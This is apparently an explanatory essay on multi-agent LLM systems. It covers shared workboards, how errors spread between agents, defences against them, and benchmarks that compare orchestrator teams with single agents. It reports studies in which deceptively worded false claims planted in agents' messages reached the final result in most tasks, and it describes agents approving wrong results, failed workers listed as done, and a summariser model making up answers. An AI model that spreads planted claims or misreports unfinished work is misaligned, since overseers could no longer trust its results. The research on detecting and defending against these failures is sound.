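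The test exaggerates the danger of ordinary mistakes, because language models give more weight to their instructions than to another agent's findings. When the researchers inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final result in at most 12 percent of tasks in nearly every setting. Deceptively worded claims reached it in 77 to 100 percent of tasks in five of the six frameworks. A worker could bring such text to a board from a web page, but the researchers inserted theirs directly, so the test doesn't show how often this would happen. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites 2024 research in which planted content spread more readily through shared memory than through separate memories.

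A store can also fill with errors when nobody is attacking it. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a single agent read from and wrote to a store of records. After the starting point, the agent wrote every false record itself, in good faith, based on what it had read, yet the false share still reached 99 percent in some runs. The false share ended up either very high or very low, and the first few steps determined which. This is only indirect evidence about a board with many writers, but it suggests that an orchestrator that can do only limited checking should devote much of it to the earliest entries.

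Later agents can also turn weak evidence into a confident answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that made forecasts in stages. In one case, the later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

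### A decision that changes after workers read it

Suppose the orchestrator first asks for each company's current directors. The user then explains that they want the directors as of the end of last year, and the orchestrator changes the instruction on the workboard. Two workers have already read the old instruction and don't check the board again. The final table mixes two dates, and checking the sources won't reveal it, because each row is correct for the date its worker used.

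*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service that marks outdated entries as inactive, and measures how long a new fact takes to become visible to other agents. Marking entries inactive protects a worker that rereads the board, but not one that keeps working from an old copy in its context. Models also often miss such changes on their own. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* cites a test in which the best models recognised that a memory was no longer valid only about 55 percent of the time.

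The board's software could handle this more reliably by numbering each version of the shared instructions and requiring workers to submit that number with their results. If a worker used version 1 after version 2 replaced it, the software would send the result back, just as it rejects work submitted under an expired claim.

Banu suggests storing both when each fact became true and when the system recorded it. Suppose a director resigned on 1 March, a worker listed her as a director on 2 March, and the resignation appeared on the board on 3 March. If the board stored only one time for the resignation, the orchestrator couldn't distinguish a late update from a worker's mistake. With both times, it can determine that the worker used the best information on the board, and it can find other results that predate the correction.

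### A subtask marked done after its worker failed

Hunt and colleagues found three failed workers whose tasks were listed as done. Two had stopped because of a server error at the company that supplied the model, and the third because of a formatting error. One of the three failed on its first call to the model, but its entry looked the same as that of a worker that had completed 31 calls.

The software had recorded each worker's exit status, but only in the worker's output folder. The board has a "failed" status that agents can set themselves, but a crashed worker can't set it.

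One of these failures did little harm. The worker had to convert a LaTeX document to PDF and report on the result. It produced the PDF and a log but stopped before writing the report. The agent that had requested the work apparently examined the files, fixed two errors in the document and posted a second task naming the exact problems to check. It would have had no reason to look if it had relied on the status alone. An orchestrator that joins ten tables as soon as their tasks are marked "done", without checking the tables, could leave out a whole block of companies.

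*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends never letting an agent's statement that it has finished replace the record of what ran. The recommendation is based on experience with agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory, and the paper doesn't measure its effect. For the companies, the board could mark a task done only if the worker exited normally and a short program finds at least one row for every company, with no empty cells and a source for each row. This would catch a dead worker or a half-finished table, but not a wrong year.

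### What studies of failures report

The best-known catalogue of these problems is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which examined 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks with failure rates of 41 to 86.7 percent. It sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: flaws in the system's design or instructions, misalignment between agents, and missing or faulty checks. One design change raised a system's success rate by 9.4 percent. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in those systems, so the failure rates are out of date, but researchers still use the categories.

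*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied them to agents that diagnose faults. Problems between agents had a prevalence of 32.3 percent, but few of these came from poor sharing. Agents withheld information in 0.8 percent of cases and ignored another agent's input in 1.9 percent, while they drifted off their task in 7.4 percent. They also approved wrong results in 9.1 percent. Faulty checks strongly predicted that the whole task would fail, probably because a mistake does little damage when a later step catches it.

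*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) looks more closely at how errors spread as agents discuss a problem over several rounds. But it studies only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same behaviour occurs in successful runs. If agents ignore one another just as often in those runs, fixing that may not improve the results.

The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes a later scheme that sorts errors by what goes wrong when one agent passes information to another. The information may be incomplete or corrupted, a reference may change its meaning, or the receiving agent may be unable to use the information. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes other work that tries to find the agent and step where a failure began. One such system trains a small model on records into which researchers had inserted faults.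 A shared board makes this search easier if it keeps every version of each entry with its author and time.

### Which defences have a measured effect?

Xie and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements. Their software sits between the agents and works as follows:

1. It splits each message into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed.
3. It passes on claims that follow from the record, and sends back those that contradict it, along with the evidence, so that the agent can rewrite the message.
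4. It labels any other claim as uncertain. A fast version passes these claims on with the label, a balanced version checks those from influential agents such as the orchestrator, and a strict version checks all of them.

They planted false claims, both plain and deceptive, and compared these versions with agents that simply reviewed their own output:

| Defence | False claim kept out of the result | Usable result without the claim | Tokens per usable result |
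|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Fast version | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced version | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strict version | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The token counts cover only successful runs. If failed runs used about as many tokens, self-review needs about 40,000 tokens for each usable result and the fast version about 24,000. Protection was weaker in LangGraph, the only framework in this test with a central orchestrator, where the three versions kept the claim out in 76 to 86 percent of runs on average.

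The researchers also tested the strict version with parts removed. When it could check claims but not block them or send them back, it kept the false claim out in only 3.1 percent of runs, compared with 2.2 percent for the undefended system, and used nearly five times as many tokens. On a board, putting a "disputed" label next to a wrong entry may therefore do little good if workers can still read and use the entry. The software should hide the entry until someone settles the dispute.

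These results probably overstate how well the method would work on research tasks. The checker could consult a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and each test tracked one claim that they already knew was false. A worker looking up directors on the web has no confirmed record to check its findings against, and a year that is off by one may not contradict anything on the board.

The effect of source links is harder to isolate. The closest measurement comes from Argus, which has no shared board, where links between findings and claims added 2.7 points. Links also help after someone discovers an error. If 60 of the 500 directors in the list have rows that cite the outdated directory, software can find those rows and reopen only their companies. Without links, a worker would have to recheck all 500.

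Undoing a mistake also requires knowing what other workers built on it. Banu recommends never overwriting an entry. A correction closes the old entry and adds a new one that points back to it, so the history stays intact. If each worker also lists the entries it relied on, the software can follow those links from the wrong entry and return every dependent subtask to the queue. Du and colleagues similarly recommend a way to undo changes to knowledge that agents share, a record of where that knowledge came from, and expert review before anyone treats it as reliable. Neither Banu nor Du and colleagues measure how much these steps would help.

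## When does an orchestrator with workers beat a single agent?

Briefs, boards, second rounds and checks all use tokens, so a team of agents is worth running only if it does clearly better than a single agent or finishes much sooner. The best-known evidence that a team can do better is Anthropic's internal test of research questions, on which Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2 percent. This is almost certainly a relative gain, for example a rise from 40 to 76 percent, but Anthropic doesn't publish the two scores.

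The team also used many more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many, which is nearly four times as many as a single agent. The comparison therefore changes the number of tokens used as well as how the work is organised. Suppose a single agent gets 40 percent of tasks right. Four independent attempts would use about as many tokens as the team and would include at least one right answer 87 percent of the time. The real figure would be lower, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions, and someone would still have to pick out the right answer. But without testing repeated single-agent attempts that use as many tokens as the team, we can't tell how much of the gain came from dividing the work.

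In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, token use alone accounted for 80 percent of the variance in performance, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together accounted for 95 percent. Anthropic takes this as support for teams, because workers with separate contexts let a system use more tokens than fit in a single agent's context. This explanation is plausible for long lists. But the 80 percent figure would also be consistent with any extra token use helping, including running a single agent for longer or having it try again. More tokens aren't always the best option either, since moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

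Anthropic says a task has to be valuable enough to justify the cost of an orchestrator with workers. It also says the design is a poor fit when all the agents need the same context or depend on one another's work, and in 2025 it put most coding in this group.

### Teams and single agents under the same limits

Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, tried to remove the difference in spending. They ran 260 configurations, combining nine models with a single agent and four team designs on six tests. Every design had the same maximum number of steps in total, so each member of a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone. These are the average success rates for single agents and for an orchestrator with workers:

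| Test | Kind of task | Single agent | Orchestrator with workers | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web search | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real programs | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
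| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The worst result was a 70 percent drop on PlanCraft, for isolated agents without an orchestrator. The average change across all four team designs and six tests was −0.3 percent. Relative changes make the gains look larger than the losses because the single agent scored so low on Finance Agent. In percentage points, the orchestrator gained 28 on Finance Agent and lost 29 on PlanCraft, and it averaged 1.5 points below the single agent over the six tests.

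The records of individual runs suggest why the two tests came out so differently. For a question about a merger, one worker could read news about regulators, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could assess the effect on its operations, all without waiting for each other. In Minecraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the material to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. The team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents. The first two jobs didn't need their own agents, because looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

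The token budgets were probably less equal than the study's design suggests. Kim and colleagues describe total tokens as matched, but elsewhere they put the teams' token use at 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's. If the teams did use more, their average of −0.3 percent is worse than it looks. On the other hand, when workers share a token limit, each has little room left after reading its brief and writing its report. The study is therefore more useful to someone with a fixed budget than to someone who could pay for longer runs.

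### The 45 percent rule

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts a system's score from the model's ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination. Two of its terms produce a rule of thumb. One gives the general effect of adding agents, and the other makes this effect smaller when the single agent already does well:

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × (single agent's score).

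The single agent's score is measured in standard deviations from the average, and the effect of adding agents reaches zero at a score of 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.170. Kim and colleagues convert this to a single-agent success rate of about 45 percent. More agents should help below that rate and hurt above it.

The threshold is very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the 0.040 estimate includes zero, running from −0.074 to 0.155. If a standard deviation is about 15 percentage points, that interval alone allows thresholds from 38 to 52 percent. The 0.236 estimate is uncertain too. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that it is no longer statistically significant after Kim and colleagues correct for related results.

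The equation as a whole also predicts poorly. On configurations left out of the fitting, it explains about 37 percent of the variation in scores (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A much simpler version, which uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add very little. The full equation picks the best design for 87 percent of the left-out configurations, but those come from the same six tests, so that result may mostly reflect which tests suit teams.

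Two of the tests, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, used only 20 tasks per configuration. An agent that succeeds 45 percent of the time could score anywhere from about 25 to 65 percent on 20 tasks, so one run often isn't enough to tell whether a model is above or below the threshold. The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several newer generations have since replaced them.

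Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 simulated conversations with six small and mid-sized models, in which an agent helped airline, shop or telephone customers while following a company policy. The multi-agent team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a second agent that read and changed the database, and a third that advised on policy. The three shared one limit on output tokens, which the researchers set based on how many a single agent had used.

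The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed basic validity checks, and tied in the other. It was 28 points worse on average over the main set of comparisons. In the two cases where the rule predicts a benefit, the team was 13 and 22 points worse. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

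Part of this was a fault in the team. The orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't rerun the full test with it. The three agents also worked mostly in turn, because a conversation has only one thread. The result is evidence against splitting a conversation by job title, but we can't infer much from it about five workers who look up fifty companies at the same time.

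### Web2BigTable against its own models

Long tables are where parallel workers ought to help most. Huang and colleagues compared Web2BigTable with the two models it runs on, each working alone, and with published results for stronger models:

| System | Model | Success rate | Row F1 | Item F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Gemini 3 Flash | 3.0 | 18.7 | 31.6 |
| Single agent | GPT-5 mini | 4.0 | 22.1 | 33.3 |
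| Single agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not given | not given | 65.7 |
| Generic team | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 38.5 | 62.2 |
| Web2BigTable | GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash | 38.5 | 63.5 | 80.1 |

A "generic team" here is an orchestrator and workers without learned rules. Huang and colleagues report scores for seven models, both alone and in a generic team. All seven scored modestly higher in the team, by 3.0 to 6.8 points of item F1.

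Web2BigTable's gain of 47 points over GPT-5 mini is so much larger that it needs another explanation. The learned splitting rules account for part of it, but even without them the system scored about 30 points higher than GPT-5 mini alone. The single agents may have been weak baselines. Both scored below every other model in the comparison, including the older DeepSeek-R1. On the Taylor Swift task they submitted only 81 and 64 rows out of more than 500, so they evidently stopped early. A better prompt might have fixed some of that. Huang and colleagues also didn't test a single agent with the learned rules. Testing one agent told to work through one tour at a time and then look for gaps would show how much of the benefit depends on parallel workers. The paper's tables give no token counts, so this comparison has the same problem as Anthropic's.

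The lead nearly disappears on XBench-DeepSearch, where the questions are hard to split. Web2BigTable answered 73 of the 100 questions, while two strong systems, MiniMax-M2 with tools and MiroFlow with GPT-5, answered 72 each. When Huang and colleagues ran three of the strong models themselves, though, they got lower scores than the published ones. They then tried the same models as workers:

| Worker model | Alone, published | Alone, their own run | As workers in Web2BigTable |
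|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 72 | 64 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71 | 65 | 69 |
| GLM-4.5 | 70 | 64 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | none listed | 28 | 73 |

The system added 3 to 6 points for the three stronger models compared with their own single-agent runs, but nothing compared with the published scores. A difference of a few points on 100 questions could easily be chance either way. Oddly, Gemini 3 Flash scored worst working alone, at 28, but made the best worker. This suggests its low score had more to do with how it ran as a single agent than with what it can do.

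### The WideSearch standings

Newer single agents have since caught up on one of the two main measures. When Wong and colleagues published WideSearch, most systems had success rates near zero and the best reached 7 percent, although several people who checked one another's work could get close to 100. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models through one service, now runs the test with one model at a time. These are the leading entry and three others from its *WideSearch* results page, in a snapshot of 21 November 2026:

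| Single model with search | Item F1 | Perfect tables | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.0 | 21.0% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.4 | 22.0% | $0.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.1 | 20.0% | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2 | 20.2% | $2.14 |

All four could search for up to 25 turns, but they read only the short excerpts in the search results and couldn't open a page or run a program. GPT-5.6 Sol still got more cells right than Web2BigTable, and took an average of 2.3 minutes per task. With a single turn of searching, it scored 79.8, almost the same as Web2BigTable's ten workers.

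Web2BigTable still produced nearly twice as many perfect tables, 38.5 percent against 21 or 22, perhaps because of its second rounds and final checks. But if item F1 is an average over tasks, its imperfect tables were considerably worse than those of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's imperfect tables scored about 80 on average, since (84 − 21) / 79 is roughly 0.80, and the same calculation gives about 68 for Web2BigTable. Someone who needs a complete list would therefore prefer Web2BigTable, though someone who will check the table anyway might prefer the cheaper single model.

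The standings aren't a like-for-like comparison. OpenRouter used 100 of the 200 tasks for these entries, while Web2BigTable's scores average four runs of all 200. OpenRouter also warns that newer models may have seen some of the answers in training, because the questions have been public since 2025. Most importantly, nobody has published a run of Web2BigTable with GPT-5.6 as its workers, so we don't know whether the team would still be ahead on perfect tables, or by how much, if both used the same model.

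### How much time parallel workers can save

A team of agents may finish sooner than a single agent even when its answer is no better. The time saved depends on the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another.

Suppose an orchestrator needs ten minutes to plan the work and merge the results, and there are six subtasks, five that take 10 minutes each and one that takes 30. One agent would need 10 + 80 = 90 minutes. With a worker for each subtask, the job takes 10 + 30 = 40 minutes, because the orchestrator has to wait for the slowest worker. Six workers thus make the job only 2.25 times faster. In general, the time is at least

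serial work + the larger of (longest subtask) and (total parallel work / number of workers).

Three workers would do just as well as six here, since one could take the long subtask while the other two shared the five short ones. To go faster, the orchestrator has to cut up the long subtask:

| Workers | Minutes with the 30-minute subtask | Minutes if it becomes three of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
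| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 |
| 8 | 40 | 20 |

Managing workers also takes time. If the orchestrator spends an extra minute on each worker's brief and report, the original job takes 43 minutes with three workers and 46 with six. If the 80 minutes of work can be split into pieces of any size, the job is fastest with about nine workers, or √(80 / 1), and takes about 28 minutes. Each worker beyond that adds more management time than it saves.

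In Anthropic's early system, one slow subagent could hold up the whole system. Letting the orchestrator start new workers while others are still running avoids some of this delay, but it doesn't shorten a subtask that can't be split.

Speedups vary widely with the task. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's report on the model with the agent swarm, gives a speedup of up to 4.5 times over a single agent on wide searches, and a rise in item F1 from 72.8 to 79.0. Wu and colleagues measured idealised speedups of only 1.4 to 1.7 times for five models on BrowseComp, where each search often depends on the one before. Their measure counts steps and ignores delays such as slow web pages.

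The most useful test of numbers comes from SLA, the system with an Advisor, because Zhang and colleagues kept the total number of tokens fixed and changed only the number of workers. More workers therefore meant fewer attempts for each. The first task was the small program that has to run in few processor cycles. The other four were long programming jobs:

| Workers | Small program, cycles (lower is better) | Hours | Dart to Haskell | Git to Zig | libexpat to assembly | Lua compiler | Average hours for the four jobs |
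|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,109 | 98.1 | 14.8 | 25.7 | 27.1 | 97.3 | 62.1 |
| 3 | 1,112 | 39.0 | 45.2 | 28.8 | 31.3 | 96.2 | 22.6 |
| 7 | 1,113 | 18.3 | 18.1 | 29.0 | 34.5 | 96.2 | 14.4 |
| 15 | 1,107 | 14.8 | 38.1 | 24.8 | 31.9 | 89.6 | 8.5 |

Fifteen workers were 6.6 times as fast as one on the small program and 7.3 times as fast on the four jobs. On the small program, the result was the same for any number of workers. The best number of workers for the four jobs was three, seven, seven and one, respectively. I wouldn't read much into those differences, because nearly every entry is a single run. The Dart scores go from 15 to 45 to 18 to 38 as workers are added, which looks more like luck than a real effect of team size.

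The number of workers mattered more when the token budget was smaller. After a quarter of the tokens, seven workers were 337 cycles behind one worker on the small program, and they caught up only later. A large team with a small budget may run out of tokens before any worker makes useful progress.

The row with one worker still has an Advisor, so this isn't quite a test against a single agent. But it does show that running workers in parallel need not use more tokens. If the workers share a fixed budget and their attempts are useful on their own, the user gets a similar result in much less time.

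### One agent that makes several calls at once

Anthropic reports that parallel work cut its research time by up to 90 percent for complex queries. Running three to five subagents in parallel can't explain all of that, because five workers save at most 80 percent of the time even if the work divides perfectly. Anthropic also had each subagent start using three or more tools at once, and the rest of the saving has to come from that change.

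A single agent can do this too. In *W&D* (Lin, Liew and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Salesforce told one agent before every step how many tool calls to make. The software ran the calls at the same time and returned all the results together. They used GPT-5 at medium effort on the first 100 questions of BrowseComp:

| Calls per turn | Accuracy, at most 10 turns | At most 25 turns | At most 100 turns | Average turns used, limit of 100 |
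|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 55% | 66% | 45.7 |
| 3 | 48% | 68% | 68% | 23.8 |
| 5 | 53% | 65% | 60% | 19.9 |
| 8 | 56% | 67% | 63% | 15.2 |

The agent reached 68 percent accuracy with three calls per turn and 66 percent with one, which is too close to tell apart on 100 questions. Making three calls per turn cut the cost per 100 questions by 36 percent, from $102.50 to $65.70, and the average time per question from 1,523 seconds to 904. A team of workers normally costs more than a single agent, but this method cost less.

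Making searches in batches saves money because the model rereads its whole history at every turn. Suppose six searches return 5,000 tokens each. If the agent makes them one at a time, it reads 5,000 tokens after the first search, 10,000 after the second and so on, for a total of 105,000. If it makes them in two batches of three, it reads 15,000 and then 30,000, for a total of 45,000. It also writes its reasoning twice instead of six times. Discounts for text the model has already read make the real saving smaller.

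Lin and colleagues found that an agent making several calls can get some benefits that resemble those of a second worker. In one case, the software failed to read a PDF about university fees, and the model that summarises pages made up an answer. The agent that made one call accepted it, but the agent that made several got conflicting made-up answers, noticed the problem and found the right figure elsewhere.

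More calls per turn didn't always help. With a limit of 10 turns, eight calls per turn did best, but with a limit of 100, five or eight did worse than one or three. Starting with three calls per turn and reducing the number later did better than making three throughout. Two open models gained little, and DeepSeek-V3.2 went from only 38 to 39 percent.

Parallel calls don't stop the context from filling up. In Lin and colleagues' system, a cheaper model first read each page and passed on only what the agent had asked for, so it did part of a worker's job without any delegation. That might be enough for a question with a single answer. A table with 500 rows would still fill one agent's context, and they didn't test tables or compare their agent with a team. For medium-sized jobs, though, it is obvious to try several calls per turn before adding an orchestrator.

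### Do stronger models need workers less?

A newer model working alone can overtake a team built from older models, as happened on WideSearch when measured by item F1. That result doesn't show whether strong models gain less from workers than weak ones do, which would require testing each model with and without workers.

Yang and Shi cite three studies in which the benefit of a team shrank as models improved, and one by Tran and Kiela in which a single agent was best or tied for best at every thinking budget except the smallest. Another study found that very small models can't collaborate well. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) ran seven single-agent and multi-agent set-ups on ten tests with GPT-4.1 and found gains on some tasks and losses on others. Its results are inconclusive because it used one fairly old model and let token use differ.

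Some newer results point the other way. Wu and colleagues ran four untrained models on BrowseComp with and without workers, under what they describe as the same budget:

| Model | Alone | With workers | Change | Tokens per question with workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-3-Flash | 59.0% | 58.0% | −1.0 | 331,000 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 63.2% | 72.3% | +9.1 | 277,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 71.2% | +6.0 | 402,000 |
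| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.4% | 75.3% | +7.9 | 350,000 |

All four models scored well above 45 percent on their own, so Kim and colleagues' rule predicts that workers should hurt every one of them. Workers helped three and hurt only the one that scored lowest alone. The gains are too large to be chance if the researchers used all 1,266 questions, as they say they did. However, they report token counts only for the runs with workers. If the single agents stopped early and used fewer tokens, part of the gain could again come from the extra tokens.

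Huang and colleagues list seven models both alone and in a generic team, and those results don't show the team's benefit shrinking as models get better either. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest score alone and gained the least. This fits the idea that a model has to be fairly good before it can write useful briefs, though the seven models span a narrow range of ability. The evidence for the strongest models is mixed. In Ding and colleagues' office tasks, delegation helped Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K3 but not GPT-5.6 Sol.

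With strong models, a single agent and a multi-agent system may succeed equally often on some tasks and differ only in speed. *RoboTeam* (2026) compares a single agent with three multi-agent systems, all running on GPT-6.1 Sol, at controlling groups of robot arms from camera images. The four systems completed 27 to 29 tasks each. On tasks that both they and the single agent finished, the multi-agent systems had median speedups between 2.3 and 2.6. The speedup was larger with more arms. With the largest groups, a typical task took the single agent 22 hours and a hierarchy of agents 5.5 hours.

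The hierarchy was 1.3 times as fast as an adaptive system in the median task, but it used 1.9 times as many tokens. In the adaptive system, an agent creates helpers only when there is work to share. Agents in the adaptive system exchanged 184 messages in the median task, compared with 471 in the hierarchy.
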